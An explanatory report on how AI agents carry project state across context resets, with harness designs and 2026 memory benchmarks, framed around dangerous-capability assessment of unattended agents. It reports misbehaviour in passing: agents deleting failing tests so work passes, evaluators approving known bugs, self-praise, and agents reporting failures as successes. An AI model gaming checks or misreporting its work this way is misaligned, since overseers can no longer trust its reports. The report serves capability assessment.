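# Carrying a project across sessions, context resets and weeks: AI agents' persistence and dangerous-capability assessment

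## What is project state, and why does it matter when judging dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability assessment uses one or more tests to judge whether an AI system could carry out or help with something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these assessments on new models and use the results to decide who gets access and what safeguards a model needs. Most of the tests give the system one task and one unbroken stretch of time to finish it. Real harmful projects tend to be messier. An intrusion can last for weeks, during which the people behind it sleep, wait for answers and hand work to one another. An AI system that can perform every step of such a project may still be unable to keep it going, because that depends on what it carries over from one stretch of work to the next.

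### Agents, context windows and sessions

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, using tools and acting on what they return. For example, it might open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop and supplies the tools, the instructions and any memory. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes guardrails in the harness.

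The model can take into account only what fits in its context window. The window holds instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the reply in progress, and engineers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model learned from in training. Current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500. An agent that reads program output all day can fill that surprisingly quickly. The engineering essay *Long-running Agents* argues that no planned context window would hold a 24-hour run.

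The model itself retains nothing between one request and the next. Training fixes its parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. Developers who use Anthropic's basic interface have to send the full history themselves.

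A session is one stretch of agent work that begins with a fresh or restored context. A context reset clears the context, leaving the agent with its training, whatever the harness restores, and whatever it can look up. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, say that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". They compare this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, where each new arrival knows nothing about the previous shift.

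### A three-week project in 31 sessions

Project state is whatever someone must know to continue an unfinished project. It has six parts: goals, limits, progress, findings, open commitments and failed attempts. That is more than most people mean by memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information across sessions, also takes a broad view, including lists of open tasks, permissions, access credentials, and effects the agent has already had on the outside world, such as a half-completed purchase.

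In an invented example, a laboratory builds a simulated company network and has an agent work on an intrusion project against it for three weeks. The work takes 31 sessions, with 30 boundaries between them. At 27 of the boundaries, the harness clears the agent's context. Two are waits of several days for another person to do something the project depends on. At the remaining one, a colleague replaces the human operator who directs the agent. The example concerns the project's bookkeeping rather than the intrusion techniques.

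| Part of project state | What it holds in the example | What happens if a session loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the project should achieve and what counts as finished | Work drifts towards some other aim, or stops early |
| Limits | Which systems lie outside the exercise, the budget, the deadline | The agent oversteps its instructions or runs out of money |
| Progress | Which steps are complete and which are half done | The agent repeats finished work or builds on unfinished work |
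| Findings | What earlier sessions learned about the network, and how certain it is | The agent searches again, or acts on a guess |
| Open commitments | Requests awaiting an answer, promises, processes still running | Nobody follows up, or the agent makes the same request twice |
| Failed attempts | What did not work, and why | The agent goes down the same dead ends, and gives defenders another chance to notice |

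Lost findings are easier to recover than lost limits or records of failed attempts. A session that lacks a finding can usually spend time and tokens looking for it again, because the fact is still there in the network. But nothing in the network shows that the first operator ruled a certain machine out of bounds, or that a session last Thursday spent four hours on an approach that failed. An agent without that information also gets no hint that it is missing.

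Records can also survive but be wrong. Ding and colleagues call it "false continuity" when an agent treats a task as open after someone has completed or cancelled it. A related failure is the stale commitment, where the agent resumes an obligation even though the conditions behind it have changed. In a three-week project, this may matter as much as forgetting, because an outdated note written with no sign of doubt gives the agent no reason to check.

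Practitioners describe similar trouble in ordinary software work. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's engineering advice, lists sessions that run out of context halfway through a feature and leave it undocumented, and later sessions that see some progress and declare the whole project finished. The teaching site walkinglabs warns that goals can shift slightly with each new session until the work no longer follows the original requirements. These accounts don't include failure rates, but they match the table fairly well.

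What has to get across in the example depends on the boundary:

- At each of the 27 plain resets, the next session needs all six parts in their current form, plus the next step. Anthropic's engineers make the same demand of a handoff in software projects: it must carry the previous agent's state and what comes next.
- At each wait, the project also needs a record of whom it is waiting for, what would count as an answer, and what to do if none comes. Something must restart the agent at the right moment. And because the simulated company carries on with its business in the meantime, the agent needs to know which findings are old enough to check again.
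- At the change of operator, a person has to be able to understand the records. The new operator needs the reasons behind earlier decisions, including those the first operator never wrote down, and a clear account of which permissions still hold.

Even a small chance of losing essential state at each boundary adds up over 30 boundaries. Suppose each boundary has the same independent chance of preserving everything essential, and a single loss ends the project. If that chance is 99%, the project gets through all 30 about 74% of the time. At 95% it does so 21% of the time, and at 90%, 4%. The odds are better in real projects, because an agent can notice a gap and fill it, and because losses probably cluster in a few hard places. Still, a test with a single reset would rarely reveal a 5% loss rate.

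### Why a bigger window or a better memory doesn't settle it

Longer context windows postpone the reset by letting the model use more text at once, but they don't solve the problem. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Ding and colleagues cite work in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long text, even though it was in the context window. An agent with a long window also still needs a way to choose what to keep after the window ends.

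Memory for facts is also different from project state. An agent with a good memory can answer questions about earlier sessions, often by searching files that persist after a session ends, such as those Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides. Researchers can test this memory by asking the agent such questions. But Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the one identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on overall recall.

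Continuing a project means choosing the right next action given what is done, promised, forbidden and changed. On day 12 of the example, the agent is waiting for an answer to a request. To continue the project, it has to notice that the answer is overdue, see which other work depends on it, and either follow up or find a way to proceed without it, all without breaking a limit set in the first week. An agent could have a context long enough to hold the whole project log, or a memory good enough to recall the day the request went out, but neither guarantees that it will do this. Conversely, an agent with a modest context window might do well if somebody keeps a tidy task list.

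Researchers have studied recall more than the upkeep of state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, while 27 offer a way to roll back decisions based on it. They present these counts as rough estimates, but they deliberately searched for work on upkeep, so their search is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

### Who or what supplies the persistence

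Persistence can come from the model, the harness or a human operator, and an outside observer often can't tell which. The model can stay on task through a long session, leave usable notes and quickly work out from someone else's notes where the project stands. The harness can store records, restart the agent and put the right text back into its context. A human operator can remember what the agent can't and tell it what to do next.

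The division of labour between model and harness can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context window filled. Summarising the earlier text (compaction) did not fix this, so they had the harness clear the context and pass a structured handoff to a fresh agent. The tendency had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session, with the harness still compacting the context automatically.

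Some kinds of persistence require very little from the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the session log outside both the context window and the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last recorded event. This protects the record, but the model still has to work out what the record implies.

In the three-week example, an operator who wrote the agent half a page of instructions each morning could supply most of the project state by hand. A success would then show what the agent, the harness and the operator can do together, but it would be little evidence of what the same agent could do if left alone.

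### From a threat model to a test

Before choosing a test, assessors normally start with a decision, such as whether to release a model, and a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe the next steps in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* The assessor narrows the threat model to concrete scenarios, works out which capabilities would make a critical difference to the attacker, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. In their example, a decision maker worries about software developers who might attack the critical infrastructure where they work. The assessment leaves out general programming skill, which these developers already have, but includes the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

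A component test covers one step of the harmful pathway in isolation, while an end-to-end test requires the agent to complete the whole pathway or a simulation of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its evaluations on proxy tasks, which should give strong evidence about the capability being assessed, and warns that ethics or cost may rule out running the whole pathway. Component tests are the obvious fallback in those cases.

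Passing every component test doesn't show that an agent can complete a whole project. Each test starts from conditions that the assessor has prepared: the right files are in place, the goal has just been stated, and nobody is waiting for a reply. In a real project, the agent has to produce those conditions in earlier sessions and recognise them in later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that strong reasoning results don't establish reliable planning or execution. It adds that several moderate abilities may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them, so component scores can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is. The paper gives no new data for these claims, but it's hard to see how isolated scores could rule out either error.

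Running the pathway end to end helps assess how an agent handles project state only if the run includes session breaks or context resets. An agent that completes the simulated intrusion in one uninterrupted session never has to recover that state. Ding and colleagues observe that benchmarks which reset the agent between tasks can't detect an action that is wrong only because of something inherited from an earlier session. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explicitly excludes long-horizon autonomous agent behaviour from its threat model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that agent benchmarks generally favour short, isolated tasks.

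Whether persistence matters for a given assessment depends on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues want assessors to concentrate on capabilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. A skilled crew that uses a model as an assistant already has persistence, because its members remember the work and keep notes. For that threat model, persistence drops out of the assessment, as programming skill did. Persistence becomes a bottleneck if the attacker means to leave the agent running unattended, and it lets one person run fifty such projects at once.

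## How do agents keep state when their context is cleared?

An unattended agent has to preserve its project state across every context reset. Engineers have several ways to do this, and most working systems combine a few of them. Each method loses different information, and the model, the harness or the developer may determine what is lost.

### Summaries of the conversation

During compaction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness sends the message history to the model, which writes a summary to replace it. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files the agent examined or changed, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and the current work. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are lost, so the agent may know that it read a file, and roughly why, but it no longer has the exact text.

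In principle, that covers most of the six parts of project state, but the model has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can drop subtle details whose importance only becomes clear afterwards. They advise developers to tune the summary prompt until it captures everything relevant, and only then to trim it. Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, and *Long-running Agents* describes goals that lose fidelity as the model summarises its own earlier summaries.

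Developers mostly control when compaction happens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* distinguishes compaction on demand, where the developer's software requests a summary, from compaction at a token threshold, where Anthropic's servers start it automatically. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. That is far below a million-token window, partly because of context rot. Developers can also keep recent messages word for word or write their own summary prompt, but the model still determines which details the summary includes.

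A gentler method clears only old tool results from the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes software that removes the oldest results first and replaces each with placeholder text to show the model that a result was removed. This suits material the agent can fetch again, such as a web page. In Anthropic's internal test on search tasks, context editing improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and by 39% when the agent also had a memory tool. In a separate 100-turn web search test, it cut token use by 84%.

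### Notes, task lists and version history

An agent can also decide what is worth keeping, write it to a file outside its context and read it back later. When Claude played Pokémon, it drew maps, kept tallies over thousands of game steps and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents, without instructions on how to organise its memory. Anthropic's engineers report that after a reset, it read its notes and continued in-game training sequences that lasted hours.

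Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends more structured notes, with one lesson per file and a one-line summary at the top. It suggests recording both corrections and approaches that worked, with the reasons for each. It also tells developers to have the model delete notes that turn out to be wrong, which guards against the outdated records described earlier.

In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic's Applied AI team recommend using two documents to hand over a whole project. One is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up, what it changed and whether the change worked. The other describes the current state of the project and its files. The log is particularly valuable because it records failed attempts, which finished code rarely shows.

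A structured task list holds less than free-form notes but leaves less room for misreading. Each entry gives a piece of work, the steps that would verify it, and its status. A developer or an agent in one session writes the list, and agents in later sessions should change only the status. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a structured format such as JSON for test results and plain text for general progress. It also suggests warning the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, since an agent can otherwise delete a failing test rather than make it pass. Prabaker and Wilson's team chose JSON partly because its models overwrote JSON files less often than ordinary text documents, though the format does not prevent overwriting.

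Version history records an agent's work without relying on the agent to describe it correctly. Git, the usual tool, stores successive snapshots of a project's files, each with a short message. In a later session, the agent can see exactly what changed and in what order, and can restore an earlier version. Git doesn't record anything the agent didn't commit, or any reasoning it left out of the messages.

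### Memory stores, orchestrators and the environment

A searchable memory store keeps information in a database, which the agent queries in later sessions for whatever seems relevant. *Long-running Agents* describes Google's Memory Bank, which extracts memories from past sessions, ties them to a user's identity and lets agents search them. An agent can miss a fact because the system never stored it or because the agent never searched for it. The essay also warns of memory drift, where an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and applies it everywhere.

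An orchestrating program can hold much of the project state. The simplest example is the Ralph loop, a script that picks the next unfinished task, builds a prompt, calls the agent, runs the tests, records the outcome and starts again. The agent doesn't need to remember that there is a project. A version for Claude Code instead keeps one session going with compaction. Prabaker and Wilson explain that if the agent tries to stop before finishing, the software sends it back to work, up to a set number of rounds.

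More elaborate orchestrators keep the complete history. Compaction can't be undone unless someone stores the original messages, and Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, stores them in its session log. The model can then retrieve part of the log, such as the events just before a certain action. Anthropic's engineers also moved credentials out of the environment where the agent's code runs. A separate program retrieves them and contacts outside services on the agent's behalf, so the project keeps its access across resets even though the agent never handles the credentials.

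Orchestration can also divide the work between a lead agent, which holds the plan, and sub-agents, which each take part of it and start with a clean context. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent can't see anything else the sub-agent learned unless the sub-agent wrote it to a file.

Finally, agents can recover state from the working environment. A software project's files, databases and tests show a good deal about where it stands, and nobody has to decide in advance what to record. Anthropic describes its latest models as extremely effective at working out state from local files. But the environment shows results much better than intentions. A half-built feature can look the same whether the agent ran out of time or abandoned the idea for good reason.

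### One full cycle in an ordinary software project

Suppose a developer has an agent build a booking website for a small hotel. The feature list has 120 entries, and the agent is in its fourteenth session. The steps below follow the session procedure that Prabaker and Wilson describe, but the details are invented.

1. The agent works on a single feature, which lets guests cancel a booking. It writes the code, opens the site in an automated browser, makes a booking, cancels it and reloads the page to make sure the cancellation held.
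2. It records the result. It commits the code, changes the feature's status to passing and adds a progress note. Its first attempt deleted cancelled bookings outright and broke the monthly report, so the site now keeps them and marks them as cancelled. Next comes the refund email.
3. The harness ends the session and clears the context.
4. A new session begins with standing instructions to confirm which folder it is in, then read the progress notes, the feature list and the recent git history. This takes perhaps a few thousand tokens.
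5. The agent checks the records against the site. It runs a setup script, starts the server and tries to make a booking, which fails. The git history shows that a colleague changed the database settings overnight. The agent repairs the connection and tests again.
6. It resumes with the refund email.

Step 5 is easy to skip because the records look complete without it. An agent that trusted the records would have built the refund email on a broken booking system, and might then have spent hours looking for the fault in the email code.

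Checks like this work well for progress and for many findings, but not for constraints. If the hotel's owner said in session 3 that the site must not store card numbers, someone has to write that down where the agent will read it in every later session, or turn it into a test.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

The cycle comes from a harness that Anthropic's engineers described in a November 2025 post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. They had found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed to build a production-quality web application from a brief request such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

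The harness targeted the two failures described earlier, in which the agent left features half-built or declared the project finished too soon. Features were left half-built because the agent attempted the whole application at once, and it then spent a lot of time in the next session getting the basic application working again. Compaction didn't solve this problem, since the summary didn't always include clear instructions.

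The engineers responded by giving the first session a different prompt from the others. This "initializer agent" writes a setup script and a progress file, makes a first git commit and expands the user's request into a feature list. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Every later session acts as a "coding agent", which makes incremental progress and leaves the code clean enough for another developer to start new work without tidying it first.

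The feature list deals with both failures. It gives each session a small piece of work, and it defines the project as unfinished while any entry is still failing. The engineers wanted the progress file and git history to quickly show a new session the state of the work.

Looking back in 2026, Wilson said a drawback of this arrangement was that the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

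### The planner, generator and evaluator of 2026

The next design, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, addressed agents' tendency to praise their own work when they graded it, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. Anthropic's engineers therefore split the job among three agents.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids detailed technical choices so that an early error doesn't spread into later work. The generator builds the application in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator then uses the running application through an automated browser, as a customer would, and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of problems.

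Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchange files until they agree on what would count as done. These files also serve as project state, because they preserve the agreement even if an agent's context changes.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning because early versions found real bugs, reasoned that they were minor and approved the work anyway. The team read the logs for places where a human would have judged differently and rewrote the instructions. It also tried showing the evaluator the generator's full working record, but Prabaker and Wilson report that a structured handoff worked better, since the full record could pass on the generator's misplaced confidence.

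The evidence for this design comes from demonstrations. In one, the engineers gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, once alone and once with the full harness. The solo version looked plausible, but its characters didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, the model planned 16 features over ten sprints, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone, and produced a playable game, though it had rough physics and a wall the player couldn't get past. The harness run took about six hours and cost $200, more than 20 times as much as the solo run.

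The difference is striking, but it comes from one pair of runs with very unequal budgets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of keeping state well from the effects of planning, outside criticism or doing more work.

The engineers then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic cut reduced performance and left them unsure which parts had mattered, so they began removing one component at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, they could drop the sprints and move the evaluation to the end of a build. They kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The simplified harness made a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124, including more than two hours of coherent work by the generator. The evaluator was still useful because it found faults such as a recording button that didn't record anything.

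### Compaction or a fresh start?

A full reset with a written handoff lets the agent start with an empty context, but the next session can use only what the handoff contains or points to. The reset also adds complexity, uses more tokens and takes longer. Compaction is simpler and preserves the continuity of the conversation, but in 2025 it didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up work early, a tendency Anthropic's engineers call context anxiety.

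The better choice has changed with the model:

| Model | What Anthropic reported | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strong tendency to finish early; compaction alone was not enough | Full resets with a structured handoff |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tendency largely gone, though compaction with only a brief request still gave poor results | One continuous session with compaction, a planner, an evaluator and shared files |
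| Claude Opus 4.6 | More than two hours of coherent building without sprints | One continuous session with compaction and a simpler harness |
| Claude Fable 5 | Occasional offers to stop or hand off in very long sessions, mostly when the harness displayed a countdown of remaining tokens | Hide the countdown, or tell the model that it has plenty of room |

According to the November post, compaction wasn't sufficient for Opus 4.5, yet the 2026 harness used compaction with the same model and dropped the resets. In the later design, the model also had a specification, agreed criteria and an outside evaluator. Opus 4.5 could probably work from a compacted conversation as long as something else preserved the plan and the definition of done.

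Anthropic's accounts also differ on when context anxiety disappeared. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 had it and Opus 4.6 did not. Two of the company's engineering posts place the change earlier, between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's post on Managed Agents describes the resets as "dead weight" by Opus 4.5. The posts seem more reliable, since one of them is the write-up of the experiments the talk drew on.

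Anthropic's current advice, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still suggests considering a new context instead of compaction, because the models are very good at recovering state from files. Anthropic gave the same advice for Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025.

How much a reset loses depends largely on where the project's state is stored. In the hotel example, nearly everything is in the code, the feature list or the notes, so a reset loses little. In a long discussion with a client, much of what matters exists only in the conversation. Anthropic's engineers therefore recommend compaction for work with a lot of back-and-forth and notes for development with clear milestones. Wilson advised testing both on the job in question, which seems right because the published evidence for either method comes mainly from engineers' experience with particular builds.

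### What products provide by default in late 2026

A developer who calls a model directly still gets very little persistence by default. Anthropic's interface offers both kinds of compaction, but both are in beta and the developer has to turn them on. OpenAI's Responses interface also has built-in compaction, according to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, documentation for software that routes requests between AI providers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes compaction as an option in its testing software.

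Finished products do more to keep state. Claude Code, for example, loads project instructions and its own notes from earlier sessions before the user types anything, and it summarises long conversations so they fit in its context window. Users once had to tell it what to remember, but by July 2026 it was saving relevant memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

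As of May 2026, Claude Code automatically reloaded only some saved information. It loaded the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever came first, and its sub-agents started without the main session's automatic memory. After compaction, it reloaded the main project instructions in full from disk, but it reloaded rules tied to particular folders only when the agent read a matching file. It also restored reusable instruction files, called skills, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest first.

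Hosted services keep more of the record. Managed Agents saves the session log automatically. Google's Agent Platform offers stored sessions and Memory Bank, which became generally available in April 2026, but developers still have to connect their agents to those services. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes how the company's development kit similarly stores information in one place and selects what the model will see.

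### Why the same model can look persistent or forgetful

Whether an agent keeps following a rule across sessions depends heavily on its harness. For example, the hotel owner might state the rule about card numbers once, in session 3, and a tester might check in session 14 whether the agent still follows it.

If a developer calls the model directly and saves no history, the rule is gone by the next request. In a long conversation with compaction, the rule survives if every summary includes it. In Claude Code, a developer can put it in the main project instructions, and it is reloaded word for word each time the context is cleared. If the developer puts it in a file inside the payments folder instead, the agent may design the customer database before it sees the rule. A tester could therefore judge the same model careless or dependable depending on the arrangement.

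The harness also affects whether an agent keeps going. A visible token countdown can prompt a model to wind down early, while telling the model that its context will be compacted automatically can prevent this. Anthropic notes that Fable 5, deep into a long session, occasionally announces its next step and then stops without taking it. If the harness replies "continue", the agent resumes after a brief pause. Otherwise the project ends there, and the log makes it look as if the agent gave up.

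Better models need less of this help. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness supplied extra tools. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness, using only screenshots.

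Harnesses can still extend what a model achieves. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, which designs computer systems and passes its knowledge from one agent to the next. Its predecessor, Glia, relied on a single agent. Well before that agent filled its context window and had to stop, it began forgetting why it had tried things. Engram outperformed Glia. On a task of moving data cheaply between cloud providers, where the published expert solution cost $626, Engram averaged $662 and reached $622 in one configuration.

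## How much do agents lose from one session to the next?

Engineers' accounts of their own builds show that a project can survive context resets, but seldom how often. Several research groups measured the loss in 2026, and their results range from almost none to nearly total, depending mostly on where the agent keeps its project state.

The most useful figure for a capability assessment is the loss from resets, or how much less often an agent finishes the same task when its context is cleared or shortened partway through. Few studies measure this directly. Most check whether a fact from an earlier session is still available to the agent, and some also check whether the agent acts on it.

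### The cost of one compaction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this loss directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks in web research, software engineering and office-style work, and kept only those that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the compressed history, with the working environment as it was when the run stopped. It finished the task 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

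Ordinary compaction probably does less damage than this. The software tasks had histories averaging under 9,000 tokens, which few harnesses would compact. The agent was also allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it had little room to redo lost work. And a task solved three times can still fail on the fourth attempt for reasons unrelated to compaction. However, the office-style tasks, whose histories averaged a more realistic 123,000 tokens, had the lowest success rate, about 32% across the twelve models, though there were only 25 of these tasks.

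The timing of the compaction had opposite effects in research and software. On web research, average success fell from 53% after an early compaction to 35% after a late one, while on software tasks it rose from 64% to 86%. One explanation is that an agent's research findings are mostly in the conversation, while its progress on software is saved in the code. To test this, Chen and colleagues withheld the summary as well as the conversation. Late in a software task, agents with only the half-finished code succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for agents with the original code and the same few actions left.

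### What fifty sessions do to a memory

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed agents for much longer. Their benchmark, AgingBench, generates conversations between an assistant and a user, such as a project manager or a software developer. It plants facts, revises some of them later and adds similar facts, such as another person's budget. The assistant answers questions at regular checkpoints, and the benchmark scores the answers by fixed rules. The study covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models, in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions.

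The results below are for GPT-6 Luna at session 50:

| Memory system | Facts gone from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | Revised facts answered with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS, a store modelled on a computer's memory layers | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
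| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Memory that repeatedly consolidates its own entries | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Memory systems that store everything rarely lose a fact, but they often return an old version of it. Systems that repeatedly rewrite their memory track the latest value better, though they lose facts that never changed.

Self-managed notes look best here, but their results depend heavily on the model. The same system lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model helps most when it writes the memory as well as reading it, because even a strong model can't use a passage that the search never returned. Replacing the model that maintains the memory partway through can also cause facts to be lost. In the worst case, a replacement at session 30 increased the share of facts lost by 64 percentage points, although it barely affected the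 search-based stores.

To find the cause of a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues ask the agent the same question again, first with perfect search over its own memory and then with the original conversation. If perfect search fixes the answer, the error was in retrieval. If only the original conversation fixes it, the agent either never stored the fact or stored it in an unusable form. If neither helps, the agent had the evidence and misused it.

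The same reasoning helps sort failures in other studies. An agent may fail to record a piece of project state, record it wrongly, fail to retrieve it, retrieve an outdated version, or retrieve the right version and ignore it.

### Not written down, or written wrongly

Some agents write no useful notes unless they are told to. In the Continual-ARC test, small grid puzzles return later with new inputs, so good notes from the first visit should make the next one cheaper. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports results for three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. One never created its memory store in 600 sessions. Another saved general advice and loaded it on nearly every return visit, with no real benefit. When told to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the harnesses avoided between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have eliminated. An operator could give that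 instruction in a sentence, so a poor result with default settings may be weak evidence of what the agent can do.

Other omissions are harder to fix, because an agent can't write down what it hasn't worked out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents in simulated worlds, where each agent left a note for its successor. By the fifth agent, notes by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra correctly stated about half of the facts about the world, although the length limit left room for all of them. On the worlds graded so far, giving the writer a record of the earlier work raised the share of facts stated correctly from 24% to 47% for Sol and from 40% to 54% for Astra.

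Agents can lose the record of a failed attempt within a few steps. *AMBER* (2026) tracked error messages in the memory of a web agent that overwrote its notes as it worked. All runs held the message after one step, 26% held it after two, and fewer than 1% held it after five. The agent repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added entries to its memory.

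Wrong notes can be worse than missing ones. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent was then more likely to stop too soon. Repeatedly rewriting notes can also do damage. In Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 received correct solutions to puzzles and repeatedly rewrote the lessons it drew from them. It then failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. An agent that only kept or deleted raw records did at least as well as every rewriting method in the comparison.

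Cleaning up old notes can also lose useful information. In one method that *StaleBench* (2026) tested, a model reviewed stored facts whenever new information arrived, and it sometimes deleted facts that the new information didn't affect. For 13% of facts, no version appeared in later search results. In *PACMI* (2026), a memory system that overwrote old values answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. An agent may need those old values to explain why a project's plan changed.

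### Not retrieved, or out of date

As an agent's memory store fills up, searches more often return similar entries instead of the right one. In AgingBench, the search-based agent rarely said it didn't know. It increasingly gave another person's value in a reply that looked normal.

*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on conversations about long projects, such as a six-month fitness programme. It has more than 2,000 dialogues in eleven scenarios, with several projects interleaved, and its questions arise naturally from the work. GPT-4o scored between 0.49 and 0.57 with four memory systems, and 0.80 when the researchers gave it the correct memories. The score measures how well a reply reflects the current state of the project. Most of the shortfall therefore came from what the memory systems stored and retrieved, and the rest from how GPT-4o used the memories. The gap between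 the scores is more informative than the scores themselves, because GPT-4o is now an old model and also graded the replies.

An agent can retrieve a fact and still fail if the fact has since changed. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark of what tool-using agents do with remembered facts. For example, a customer and an agent agree on a refund amount in one episode, a later episode may revise it, and in another the agent must issue the refund. An automated check confirms that the amount isn't available outside the earlier episodes. Across 23,440 episodes in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, agents without memory almost never completed the tasks that required it.

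When facts had been revised, agents with a memory that searches past episodes had success rates from 0.30 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of work. Agents with a structured store that overwrote old values scored between 0.70 and 1.00, and those with a running summary scored between 0.80 and 1.00. Adding search to the structured store made results worse because the search brought back old values.

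Summaries did well in MERIT, but in AgingBench a running summary lost more than half of the facts. Length probably explains much of the difference. MERIT's projects last four to six episodes, so a summary has few chances to drop something, while AgingBench runs for at least fifty sessions. Success over a few sessions is therefore weak evidence about a project with 30 session boundaries.

Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from giving an agent memory. In MERIT's simplest customer-support tasks, replaying the full history cost about 0.13 cents per episode, 2.7 times as much as running without memory. In each type of work, the most economical memory system achieved 2.7 to 3.9 times as much success per extra dollar as full replay.

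*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to check whether old information still holds. In each of its 161 tasks, an agent deals with a simulated user over several sessions and has to take actions such as making a reservation. The best of five models, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, but all three times on only 48%. The most common error was skipping tool calls, especially calls that would have checked the user's current situation, such as their membership status. A skipped check counts as a failure even if the final outcome is right, so these figures may understate how often an agent would get what its operator wanted.

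Successful experience with a tool can make agents careless. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that such agents stopped checking the tool's results and, after the tool silently changed, reported failures as successes. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience of it.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that outdated memory can be worse than none. In its tests, agents navigated a space containing lethal squares. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 28.8% with no memory to 14.4% with outdated memory, and its death rate rose from 28.0% to 74.4%. An oracle that marked outdated entries for removal raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, so most of the harm came from trusting old entries without checking them.

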